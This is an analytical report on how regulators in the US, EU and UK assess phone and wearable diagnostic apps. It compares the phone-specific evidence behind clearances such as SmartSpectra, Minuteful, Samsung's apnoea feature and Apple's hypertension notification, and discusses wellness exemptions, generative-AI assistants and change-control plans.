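The simplest way to meet the rule is to allow only the phones the company has tested. SmartSpectra, from the US company Presage Technologies, is a strict example, an app that measures pulse and breathing from a video of the face. Its predicate was Oxehealth's system. The FDA's clearance letter and summary (2026) allow it to run only on a Samsung Galaxy S24 or an iPhone 16 Pro. A Presage technician checks the room's lighting, fixes the phone in a static mount and confirms that the installation works. Device-management software blocks installation on any other hardware. Only trained health workers may use the app, on healthy people aged 18 to 70 at routine visits.

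Presage supported the clearance with two studies. The first, at Baylor College of Medicine, had 111 people with usable data and compared the pulse readings with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The second had 99 and varied the lighting, the distance from the camera and the heart rate. Presage reported the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large errors extra weight. The limit for this error was 3 beats per minute.

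| Study | Error on the Android phone | Error on the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Baylor | 1.73 (96 people) | 1.77 (92 people) |
| Second study, at rest | 1.34 (85 people) | 1.52 (62 people) |
| Second study, raised heart rate | 1.51 (77 people) | 1.81 (59 people) |

The highest upper bound of any 95% confidence interval was 2.21, so both phones were well within the limit. This is much better evidence than a finding of "no significant difference" between them. For breathing rate, Presage pooled 555 readings from 95 people, and about 95% of the errors were no more than 2.2 breaths in either direction.

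The sample sizes are less reassuring. In the second study, the resting result covers 85 of the 99 people on the Android phone but only 62 on the iPhone. Presage may not have tested both phones on everyone, or the iPhone may often have failed to produce a reading. The Baylor study measured how often the system captured a reading, but the public summary omits that rate.

These conditions make the phone similar to a hospital instrument. Presage controls the phone model, mount, lighting and user training, but not the operating system, because the phone must have the latest security patches and Apple and Samsung decide what other changes come with them.

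The company's announcement (Presage Technologies, 2026) makes the clearance sound broader than it is. Its headline is about making contactless vital signs "Available for Free", and its opening sentence describes the clearance by operating system, starting with iOS. iOS runs on every iPhone, but the FDA cleared only one iPhone model. SmartSpectra is a kit that other developers can build into their apps. A developer who put it in an app for patients to use on their own phones at home would break the conditions on the mount, the installation and the trained user, even if every patient had the right iPhone.

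An app from the Hong Kong company PanopticAI also measures pulse and breathing from the face. The FDA (2026) cleared its latest version, which added breathing, in May for the iPhone 13 Pro and the fifth-generation iPad Air, for use by health professionals on adults aged 18 to 60. The company tested it on 73 people against a monitor of the carbon dioxide they breathed out, and observers who couldn't see the app's result counted the breaths by hand. The claimed range is 6 to 34 breaths a minute. Few people at rest breathe that slowly or that fast, so the company added readings from people who breathed in time with a metronome.

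PanopticAI's summary reports that the study met all its goals, but it gives neither the size of the error nor separate results for the phone and the tablet. Its list of devices is as short as Presage's, with much less public evidence to support it. The list allows iOS 16.0 "or above", which includes versions that did not yet exist. It is stricter about hardware. The iPhone 13 Pro came out in 2021, and a doctor who replaces it with a newer model can no longer use the app as cleared.

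### When the named phone was not in the study

Two older apps for sleep apnoea show that a phone named in an app's FDA documents was not necessarily tested. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe shallowly during sleep, and doctors count 15 or more such events an hour as moderate to severe. DROWZLE uses a phone within 24 inches of the pillow to record sound, which it combines with questionnaires. Its FDA letter and summary from July 2019, republished by Innolitics, limit it to the iPhone 7, 8 and X.

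The recordings behind that clearance came from 242 people in three US sleep laboratories in 2015 and 2016. Of the three cleared models, the iPhone 7 went on sale only in September 2016, and the iPhone 8 and iPhone X came out in late 2017, after the recordings were made. The summary does not name the phones used for the recordings or describe any comparison between them and the cleared models. DROWZLE's sensitivity of 93.7% and specificity of 63% were therefore measured mostly or entirely on other phones.

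SleepCheckRx, from the Australian company ResApp Health, used DROWZLE as its predicate. The app requires only a "compatible smartphone", according to the record in Innolitics' *SleepCheckRx* (July 2022). ResApp tested whether compatible phones performed equivalently, but the summary gives no models, results or margin. At the time, the app worked only on iPhones, and the company planned to seek a separate clearance for Android, according to FDAnews' *ResApp’s SleepCheckRx Receives 510(k) Clearance* (2022).

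ResApp recorded people overnight at home, alongside a full sleep study. The app identified 109 of the 122 people with moderate to severe apnoea, a sensitivity of 89.3%, and correctly ruled it out in 76 of the 98 others, a specificity of 77.6%. It missed more people with apnoea than DROWZLE did and raised fewer false alarms. ResApp described the results as comparable, and the FDA accepted the two apps as substantially equivalent.

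DROWZLE's predicate was the SleepStrip II, a sensor that rests on the lip and measures airflow. Two findings of substantial equivalence thus led from a lip sensor to any compatible phone on a bedside table. Both apps were also tested against a proper sleep study, so the evidence for their accuracy does not rest on the predicate alone. There is less evidence that the phones patients used perform as well as the phones that made the study recordings.

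### Sampled phones

PreemptiveAI tested its software on a few phones and asked the FDA to accept it on more. The software measures the pulse from a 30-second video of a fingertip, and other companies can build it into their apps. The FDA cleared it in February 2026 for prescription use by adults without known or suspected irregular heart rhythms. The clearance letter and summary, republished by Innolitics, describe software for Android and iOS devices and list no permitted models.

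PreemptiveAI chose as its predicate FibriCheck, a fingertip app for irregular heart rhythms that the FDA had cleared under a rule for equipment that sends ECGs over a telephone line. The FDA therefore did not clear PreemptiveAI's software under the camera rule, and that rule's special controls on hardware did not formally apply, although the software estimates pulse from video. Two products that do much the same job can face different written requirements because their makers chose different predicates.

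The clinical study enrolled 111 people and used four phone models. The summary reports an overall error within 3 beats per minute, but it doesn't name the models, give the error for each, or state whether every participant used all four. It also lists 34 participants with irregular heart rhythms, who are outside the product's intended users, leaving 77 who resemble those users.

Four phones are far too few to show on statistics alone that other phones are accurate, so the argument for accepting more has to depend on what is being measured. That argument is strongest for pulse, as Google's test of 20 phones suggests. PreemptiveAI also limits its readings to pulses between 50 and 125 beats per minute, which excludes the high rates at which one of Google's phones was inaccurate.

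The software's quality check divides the video into overlapping 10-second windows and tests each by autocorrelation, which compares the wave with a copy of itself shifted in time. If the wave repeats regularly, the two match well when the shift equals one beat. A neural network then estimates the pulse from each window that passes, and the app shows the average. If no window passes, the app shows a "Low Signal Quality" message.

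This check should reject most noise, because noise doesn't repeat. It might still accept a recording with steady, repeating movement, like the two that caused wrong readings on a moving phone in Google's study. One good window is enough for a result, so some readings are based on 10 seconds of video. PreemptiveAI's summary does not include the number of recordings the check rejected on each phone.

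### Checking the picture instead of the phone

The Minuteful kidney test, from the Israeli company Healthy.io, works with a wide range of phones. A user dips a paper strip in urine, lays it on a printed colour board and photographs the two together. One pad on the strip responds to albumin, a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys, and the other to creatinine, which indicates how concentrated the urine is. Software on a server reads both colours and reports the albumin-to-creatinine ratio as normal, abnormal or high.

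For the first clearance, in July 2022, Healthy.io used 16 phones from seven manufacturers, ranging from an LG G5 with Android 6 to an iPhone 13. According to the FDA's decision summary, republished in Innolitics' *Minuteful*, the company pooled and diluted urine samples from 57 patients to get concentrations close to the boundaries between result categories, then tested them with all 16 phones. This was a good way to find differences between phones, because a phone that made the pads look slightly too blue would have moved a boundary. The FDA concluded that the boundaries were the same on different phones.

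The company then produced the worst pictures that the app would accept.

| Problem | What the company tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tinted light | The strongest red, green and blue light the app allows | Results unaffected |
| Dim or bright light | The darkest and brightest conditions the app allows | Results unaffected |
| Distance and angle | The nearest, farthest and most extreme angles the app allows | Results unaffected |
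| Shadow | Six patterns at two strengths | App blocked three patterns; the others did no harm |
| Blur | 14 combinations of poor focus and movement | App blocked the worst; the others did no harm |
| Misplaced strip | Eight positions | App blocked four; the others did no harm |
| Dirty board | Urine, coffee and ink in several patterns | App blocked some; the others did no harm |

This method tests the software's limits as well as its accuracy. If the results are right in the dimmest light the app accepts, they should also be right in better light, whatever the phone. The argument is weaker for combinations of problems, because the summary describes one problem at a time and a picture could be slightly dim, blurred and tilted without crossing any single limit. The stress tests also used samples at three set levels, and the company tested samples near the boundaries separately.

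In the accuracy study, which used only two phone models, 466 adults without medical training tested their own urine with an iPhone 11 or a Google Pixel 3a. All of them completed the test. A trained operator then tested the same urine on a clinic machine that reads the same make of strip. The two methods gave the same category for 432 people, or 92.7%. The phone test gave a normal result for five of the 190 people whose machine result was abnormal or high, and an abnormal result for 22 of the other 276. Because both methods rely on the same chemistry, the study shows that the phone reads a strip about as well as the machine does, but it does not show how well the strip finds kidney disease.

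In September 2023, the FDA cleared a version that takes more control of the camera's exposure and white balance. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how Healthy.io repeated the boundary test and the stress tests on eight phones, without a new study of patients. Only the iPhone 11 was also on the earlier clearance's list, so the two clearances together cover 23 models. According to the FDA database, the agency received the application in September 2022 and took 347 days to decide.

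According to Healthy.io's summary, as republished by Innolitics, the company's image checks make the test "essentially" independent of the type of phone. This claim is better supported than any other in these records, because the board gives every picture a reference, the app rejects pictures outside tested limits, and the company checked the result categories on many phones. It is still too strong, since the company blocks incompatible phones and operating systems from downloading the app.

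### What each approach leaves out

The table sets the evidence for the main accuracy study beside the phones each product may use.

| Product | Phones allowed | Phones in the accuracy study | People with results | Accuracy published by phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROWZLE (2019) | iPhone 7, 8 and X | Not named | Up to 242 | No |
| SleepCheckRx (2022) | "Compatible" phones | Not named | 220 | No |
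| Minuteful (2022) | Any the app does not block | iPhone 11, Pixel 3a | 466 | No |
| PreemptiveAI (2026) | Android and iOS, no list | Four, not named | 111 | No |
| PanopticAI (2026) | iPhone 13 Pro, iPad Air | Not named | 73, for breathing | No |
| SmartSpectra (2026) | Galaxy S24, iPhone 16 Pro | One Android, one iPhone | 111 and 99 | Yes |

Limiting a test to a list of named phones can give the strongest evidence, but only if the company publishes results for each phone. The limit excludes people because of the phone they own or where they are. Nobody can use SmartSpectra at home, and a clinic can't use it until Presage has installed it. PanopticAI excludes professionals whose phones aren't on its list, even if those phones are newer and better.

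Testing only a sample of phones shuts out few people at the start, but it puts the risk on owners of untested phones, who get readings that look like any others. This is tolerable for a spot check of the pulse, because the user can repeat it or count by hand. It would be much harder to defend for a cancer test, where the user has no way to notice a mistake.

Input checks exclude people during the test, when the app rejects their photograph. This could happen more often to people with dim homes, shaking hands or poor eyesight. All 466 participants in Healthy.io's study completed the test on the first attempt, but they all used one of two phones. The approach also needs a reference object in the picture and a known target. A coloured pad meets these requirements, but a rash has no fixed shape or colour to check against.

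All six products are prescription-only, so a professional considers the result before any decision about treatment. This may have made the regulator more willing to accept gaps in the phone evidence. People can use the two watch features below without a prescription.

### When one company makes the sensor and the software

Samsung's sleep apnoea feature works on its own watches and phones. The watch shines light into the wrist to estimate blood oxygen, then counts the dips that occur when breathing stops. It reports signs of apnoea only if two nights within ten days both show at least 15 events an hour. Samsung made a De Novo request because the feature had no predicate device. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Sleep Apnea Feature* sets out the evidence and the special controls for later products of this kind. Those controls require tests of hardware compatibility and of how the product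 handles poor signals, and the label must specify the compatible hardware and operating system.

Samsung could test every part of the system. It checked that the watch supplied oxygen readings at the right frequency and that the motion sensor met limits for sensitivity and noise. It compared the oxygen readings with arterial blood samples from people with a range of skin tones. When its sleep detection changed, it ran the old clinical data through the new version to see whether the results still held. The feature gets its data through private software interfaces and checks that it is running on approved hardware. An outside developer would not have access to those interfaces or the specifications.

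Samsung's apnoea feature met the goal set in advance for sensitivity but missed the one for specificity. Samsung enrolled 620 people, of whom 470 counted towards the accuracy figures. The feature detected 167 of the 202 people with moderate to severe apnoea (82.7% sensitivity) and correctly gave a negative result for 235 of the 268 others (87.7% specificity). Samsung then reviewed the 33 false positives and found that ten were people with no earlier diagnosis who had moderate to severe apnoea on one night and mild apnoea on the other. Excluding those ten raises specificity to 91.1% (235 of 258), which meets the goal.

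The FDA accepted this argument. It is medically reasonable, since those ten people had something worth finding. But it is statistically weak, because Samsung examined only the errors that counted against it, after seeing the result. A similar search among the people the feature had correctly cleared might have found some with one bad night, and counting them as missed would have lowered the sensitivity.

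In September 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Apple's notification for high blood pressure. Its predicate, the previously cleared device it was compared with, was hospital software that looks for a thickened heart muscle in ECGs. The FDA accepted the comparison because both use machine learning to flag one heart or circulation problem for follow-up. Since the predicate detects a different condition, the clinical evidence had to come almost entirely from Apple's own studies.

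Apple (2025) describes the method in *Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch*. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of the pulse wave while the wearer sits still. A neural network, trained without blood pressure readings on data from more than 86,000 people, reduces each recording to a set of features. Simpler models, trained with home cuff readings, turn those features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average exceeds a threshold. Averaging removes much of the random error, but not a constant shift from a new sensor, which would move every score in the same direction.

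Apple asked 2,229 adults without a diagnosis of high blood pressure to wear a watch for 30 days and take cuff readings twice a day, which provide a far better reference than one reading in a clinic. The feature's overall sensitivity was 41.2%. It alerted 151 of 281 people (53.7%) with the more severe form of high blood pressure, but only 90 of 304 (29.6%) with the milder form.

The FDA's summary reports that the feature met its goals but doesn't list them. A document from Japan's regulator, the PMDA, gives them as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Apple chose a threshold to limit false alarms, which makes sense for a feature that runs unprompted on a very large number of people. But with a sensitivity goal this low, a feature that missed two in three people with high blood pressure could still have passed.

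The Japanese figures include 15 people with high blood pressure and too little watch data as missed cases, which lowers the sensitivity slightly. Apple's main analysis instead left out 366 of the 2,229 participants because they lacked enough watch or cuff data or had seriously broken the study's rules.

Those exclusions disproportionately affected people with darker skin. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analysed, so about 32% of them were left out of the analysis, compared with 14% of everyone else. The watch may have had more trouble reading the pulse through darker skin, or these participants may have worn it less or taken fewer cuff readings. The figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists women as 43.1% of those enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would mean more women were analysed than enrolled. Among people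 who were analysed, accuracy did not differ clearly by skin type.

More people receive false alarms the longer they use the feature. In a separate two-year study, Apple checked six 30-day periods for each person. By the end, about 13.6% of the 187 people without high blood pressure had received an alert, compared with 7.7% after one period in the main study. If each period carried an independent 7.7% risk, the share would have reached 38%. The errors must therefore come mainly from lasting traits of certain people, perhaps of their blood vessels, rather than from chance. By the same reasoning, if the watch misses a person's high blood pressure in the first month, it may well miss it in later months too.

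Neither the FDA's summary nor Apple's paper gives accuracy for separate watch models, although the feature works on the Series 9, the Ultra 2 and later models other than the SE. The FDA did clear Apple's plan for testing the feature on new hardware, together with the feature itself. Each participant will wear two watches, one on each wrist, for 30 days. The watches will be randomly assigned to wrists and swapped on day 15, so that differences between wrists are not mistaken for differences between watches. Apple must then show that the feature on the new hardware is not worse than the original release by more than an agreed amount, which the public summary omits. Apple can run this test before a new watch goes on sale, but a company that makes only software usually has to wait until a new phone is on sale.

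## What do the rules require, and which products fall outside them?

The companies behind the six prescription products above went to the FDA because they wanted to sell medical devices. Many products that take similar measurements with similar sensors never go through regulatory review. In both the United States and Europe, whether a product needs review depends largely on what the company claims it is for.

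### Why the FDA regulates the app and not the phone

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Phones are sold for general use, so when an owner installs a diagnostic app, the app is the medical device and the phone is not. The FDA judges each software function separately and applies the same policy on every platform, so it treats a program that looks for irregular heartbeats the same way on a phone as on a hospital computer. Companies that only distribute apps, such as app store owners, do not count as device manufacturers. A phone manufacturer becomes one if it sells its own diagnostic software, as Apple did with its blood pressure notification.

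A phone manufacturer can't test its camera updates against every medical app on the market, so this would be hard to arrange differently. But it leaves the developer with all the legal responsibility for the test and no control over the camera.

The FDA uses enforcement discretion for software functions that pose little risk, such as helping people manage a condition without specific treatment advice. This software is legally a device, but the agency does not expect a submission. In 2016, Congress removed other software from the legal definition of a device, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and some tools that advise health professionals, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

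### Adding phones under a change plan

The FDA's main advice on evidence for medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It covers what a company should submit and how it should manage the product afterwards. It recommends that training and test data represent the intended patients, the places of use and the measurement inputs. The inputs to a phone-based test come from whatever phones people own, so a company that had tested only new iPhones would have to explain why it left out other phones. The company and its reviewer decide how many phones are enough, and the recommendations are not binding on either.

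*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, from FDA's device centre, listed finalising the draft as a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA normally reviews one fixed version of a device, so a company that later makes a significant change needs a new submission. Healthy.io waited 347 days for clearance of its revised kidney test, and phone manufacturers released a new generation of phones in that time. In 2022, Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes a developer may make later without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), advises companies to describe the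 changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

A developer whose skin app has clearance for three phones could use a PCCP to add a fourth. The plan would first define which phones qualify, perhaps by camera resolution and operating system. It would then describe a study in which each participant uses both the new phone and one of the original three, with the threshold unchanged and the equivalence margins fixed in advance. Finally, it would assess the harm if a faulty phone passed and explain how the company would remove that phone from the list. When the FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, one of its examples was a phone app for skin marks, and the planned changes included use with other cameras.

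A PCCP removes the wait for a review, but the developer still has to pay for the study, which by the earlier calculation could need about 314 people with the disease for each new phone. Few developers could afford that for every new model, so PCCPs suit tests such as pulse, which can rely on a simpler comparison.

A PCCP also covers only changes the developer makes. A plan could commit the developer to retesting after each major update from Apple or Samsung, but it can't delay the update.

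### Measurements sold for wellness

A company can avoid FDA review by selling a general wellness product, meaning a low-risk product intended for healthy living and not for diagnosis or treatment. On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its policy on these products to cover wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability with non-invasive sensors, such as the optical sensors in a watch.

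The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) lists the conditions for general wellness products. The company must not intend the product to diagnose or treat disease, or to replace a device the FDA has authorised. The product must not prompt specific clinical action. If its readings look like clinical ones, as blood pressure readings do, the company must have validated them.

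The law firm Covington sets out further limits in Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). Together, these conditions mean that one sensor can fall under different rules depending on the company's claims:

| What the product does or what its maker claims | Treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Shows validated blood pressure readings with sleep and pulse, without mentioning disease | General wellness, no review |
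| Suggests that seeing a health professional may help, without naming a disease or calling the reading abnormal | General wellness, no review |
| Claims "medical grade" accuracy or equivalence to a cleared device | Medical device |
| Warns the wearer of possible high blood pressure | Medical device |
| Measures glucose with tiny needles, even if sold only for wellness | Medical device |

Covington points out that companies are in an awkward position because they must validate such readings but may not advertise clinical accuracy. For users, the larger problem is that no regulator examines the validation before sale, so a company can choose a lenient method, such as testing people who sit still just after calibration, as in the Galaxy Watch study.

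The permitted notification is also hard to write. Covington asks how a product could tell users that a reading is outside the wellness range without implying that it is abnormal. Normal-looking readings may matter more, because a wearer who sees 118/76 every morning will probably conclude that their blood pressure is fine, although the company has made no such claim.

The policy's examples are mostly wearables, but its wording refers to non-invasive sensing in general, so a phone app that estimates blood pressure through the camera might also qualify. A successor to Instant Blood Pressure, the app that missed about 78% of high readings, could then go on sale without review if its maker had validated the readings and avoided medical claims. An honest validation would have kept the original app off the market. But without review, that safeguard depends on the company being honest or the FDA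 investigating after the app goes on sale.

### The WHOOP case

The revision followed a dispute with WHOOP, a Boston company that sells screenless fitness bands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates daily systolic and diastolic pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. On 14 July 2025, the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter for selling the feature without clearance or approval. Less than three weeks earlier, according to *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025), the US health secretary had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP's among them.

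Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025) summarises the FDA's argument that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so anything that estimates it is meant for diagnosis. The FDA also held that Whoop's feature was not low risk. According to the technology site nextpit, the agency feared that a false reading could lead to the wrong medication, with possibly life-threatening results.

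WHOOP replied that its blood pressure feature was for a healthy lifestyle, not for diagnosing or curing anything. But it had advertised "medical-grade" insights, which the FDA cited against it, and the band that included the feature was called the WHOOP MG, short for medical grade. Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company refused in August to switch the feature off.

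The January 2026 revision dropped the argument that blood pressure is inherently medical. One of the FDA's new examples of a wellness product is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep quality, pulse and blood pressure (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). That description closely fits WHOOP's band.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its close-out letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), bases the decision on changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling. The company therefore did not simply win the argument, although it is now FDA policy that a blood pressure estimate can be a wellness feature, as WHOOP originally argued.

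The dispute did little to show how accurate the feature is. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP said that it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked it against clinical readings, and that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The FDA did not need to, because its case was that WHOOP was selling a medical device without permission, which would be illegal however accurate the device was.

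### Assistants that interpret photographs

The legal status of general-purpose AI assistants is unsettled. They will comment on a photograph of a rash or a test strip, but their developers mostly sell them as tools for any task. The exemption for tools that advise health professionals would not cover an assistant promoted for diagnosing rashes, because that exemption applies only when the user is a professional and excludes software that analyses medical images. Without such promotion, a company can argue that diagnosis is not the assistant's intended use.

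In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would not shut down such a tool over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). By June, the FDA appeared not to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, it had given RecovryAI's patient-facing application breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell.

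In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper rates risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The scales are hard to apply when, for example, a user sends an assistant a photo of a mole. An assistant that lists possible causes is only giving information, but if it then tells the user there is no need to see a doctor, it is close to directing their care. If the mole is a melanoma, the harm could be severe.

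Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the forms of testing under discussion. A company might first test its system on benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety and ability to handle new conditions, then confirm the results on real patients' data. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the system runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The FDA also asks whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

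The paper raises the question of how a company should detect changes to a general-purpose model that another company supplies and updates. Developers of phone tests have the same problem with cameras. A diagnostic product that ran on another company's model and accepted pictures from any phone would have both problems, and a change in either the model or the camera could reduce its accuracy.

None of this is binding, and the FDA hasn't decided whether it would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI this fiscal year. For now, no regulator has checked the opinions that assistants give on photographs of moles, for any phone.

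### Selling first and collecting evidence later

The discussion paper asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency is already trying this in a pilot called TEMPO, which covers digital devices in general, including some with generative AI. The pilot is linked to a new Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

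The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer their devices to patients in the payment scheme without prior authorisation. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk. Each company collects data on how well its device works and reports problems, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation eventually. The agency plans to accept up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce rules on informed consent and ethics review. This is a larger concession, because patients would be contributing evidence on an unproven product.

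FDA's TEMPO pilot had four participants by August 2026, according to MedTech Dive. They include Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone under a clinician's oversight, and SonderMind, which offers a phone app for anxiety and depression. Dexcom, the first company chosen, has a glucose programme that is also meant to help screen for diabetes. FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses.

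None of the four interprets photographs, so the pilot won't directly show whether the approach suits camera-based diagnosis. The approach should work better for treatment than for diagnosis, because a programme meant to lower blood pressure can measure the result in each patient, but a missed melanoma may go unnoticed for years.

### Action against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any seller that lacks evidence for its advertising, whether or not the product is a medical device. In February 2015, it announced cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that estimated melanoma risk from a user's photo of a mole. The FTC charged that the marketers had no adequate evidence that the apps could do this. MelApp's seller agreed to pay $17,963, and one of Mole Detective's sellers agreed to pay $3,930. Both settlements barred further claims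 to detect melanoma unless human clinical tests proved them.

In December 2016, the FTC settled its case against AuraLife over Instant Blood Pressure. The agency obtained a judgment of about $596,000 but suspended payment because the company could not afford it. By then, the app had been off sale for about 17 months.

Small penalties imposed after the app is off the market are a weak deterrent, though the public record may warn other sellers. The FTC also needs a claim to dispute. A wellness product that follows the FDA's policy makes no medical claims, so the FTC has less to act on, even if the readings are poor. The FTC would still have a case if an advertisement called those readings accurate.

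### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation deals with phones more directly than the US rules do. Annex I sets requirements for every device. Point 17.3 requires developers of software for mobile platforms to consider the platform's features, such as the "size and contrast ratio of the screen", and its use in a "varying environment as regards level of light or noise". Point 17.4 requires them to set "minimum requirements concerning hardware" for the software to run as intended.

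These provisions require developers to consider conditions such as a dim bedroom or a noisy clinic. The example in 17.3 concerns the screen, which affects how people read a result, rather than the camera, which affects whether the result is right. But the reference to light and noise also applies to a photograph of a mole or a recording of a cough. As in US drug trials, it is easier to set a minimum hardware specification for frame rate than for colour processing. The regulation does not set how many phones a study must include.

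The regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent certification body has to assess the developer before the software goes on sale. The EU also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, so there too a company's description of its product can decide whether anyone reviews it.

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for medical devices that need such an assessment and either are AI systems or use AI for a safety purpose. Their training and test data will have to take account of the setting in which people will use the system, which for a home test should include the range of phones they own. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028.

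The requirements may change again before they apply to devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements and relax the classification of some software. Supporters see the overlap between the two laws as duplication, but the AI Act has more detailed rules on data than the device regulation. Unless those rules were replaced, developers would lose one explicit reason to test in realistic settings.

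Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law, and it also accepts many products certified under the current EU rules. Under the 2002 regulations, developers can market much diagnostic software by declaring for themselves that it complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move more of this software into classes that need an independent assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme for working through difficult cases with companies. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop rules better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

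The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles are non-binding, but three of them are relevant to phones. Datasets should represent the intended patients and the measurement inputs. Test data should be independent of training data, including in how developers acquired them. Testing should reflect the conditions of clinical use.

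A careful developer could derive most of a good phone study from these three principles. But a salesperson could also call a study on two new phones representative, and the principles contain no precise requirement that a regulator could cite against the claim.

### The case for lighter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that the alternative to a phone test is often no test. Many people with high blood pressure do not know they have it, and many people with a worrying mole live far from a dermatologist. The home trial of CaptureTumor found 19 undiagnosed eye-surface cancers. A rule that kept such a product off the market for two more years would leave people like these undiagnosed for longer, a harm that accuracy studies would not measure.

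The speed of review also matters. Makary argued that the FDA's old model does not fit software that improves over time. A review of one version on one list of phones can be out of date by the time it ends. For products that don't claim to be medical grade, he said, "let's let the market decide", with doctors choosing which ones to recommend. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access, discourage investment and hand leadership to other countries. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents device makers and AI companies, but it acknowledges that rules can err in either direction.

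Some measurements, such as pulse rate, also carry little risk on any phone, so requiring a clinical study for each phone would raise costs and improve safety very little.

### The case for stricter rules

Users often can't tell when a diagnostic test is wrong, which weakens the argument for letting the market decide. About half of the surveyed users of Instant Blood Pressure, for example, thought it was accurate. Buyers can reject a map app that sends them to the wrong street because they notice the mistake, but when a skin app classifies a melanoma as harmless, they see no sign of the error, at least until much later.

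Supporters of stricter rules can also point to how little anyone knows about the effects of AI devices already on the market. Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and the medical literature for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. For three (0.2%), researchers had evaluated outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

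The number doesn't mean that the other 1,354 devices went untested. Most clearances rest on some measurement of accuracy, and diagnostic tools in general seldom go through trials that measure patient outcomes. A search like Lunde's can also miss studies that don't name the product. Most of the devices are for hospital use, so the analysis has no specific findings about phones. But it undermines the assumption that clearance shows a benefit to patients. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often enables sale in poorer countries, whose patients, clinics and equipment may differ from those in the original studies. For phone-based tests, the phones will probably differ too.

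Whether a weak test does more good than harm depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people have high blood pressure and don't know it, and some of them would have had a cuff reading this year anyway. Suppose also that half of those who would not have had a reading get one if a new device gives them a positive result, and half of those who would have had one skip it if the result is negative. The table shows how many of the 1,000 get a cuff reading.

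| Share who would have had a check anyway | No device | Device detects 22% | Device detects 41% | Device detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 160 | 255 | 500 |
| 50% | 500 | 360 | 455 | 700 |

The first two detection rates are those of Instant Blood Pressure and Apple's notification. Where few people get checked, even the worst device finds 60 more cases than no device, which supports lighter rules. Where half would have been checked anyway, the same device finds 140 fewer cases than no device, and a device has to detect at least 50% of cases to avoid doing harm. The calculation leaves out false alarms and the quality of care after the check. It probably underrates Apple's feature, which may reassure people less because it sends no message instead of showing a normal reading.

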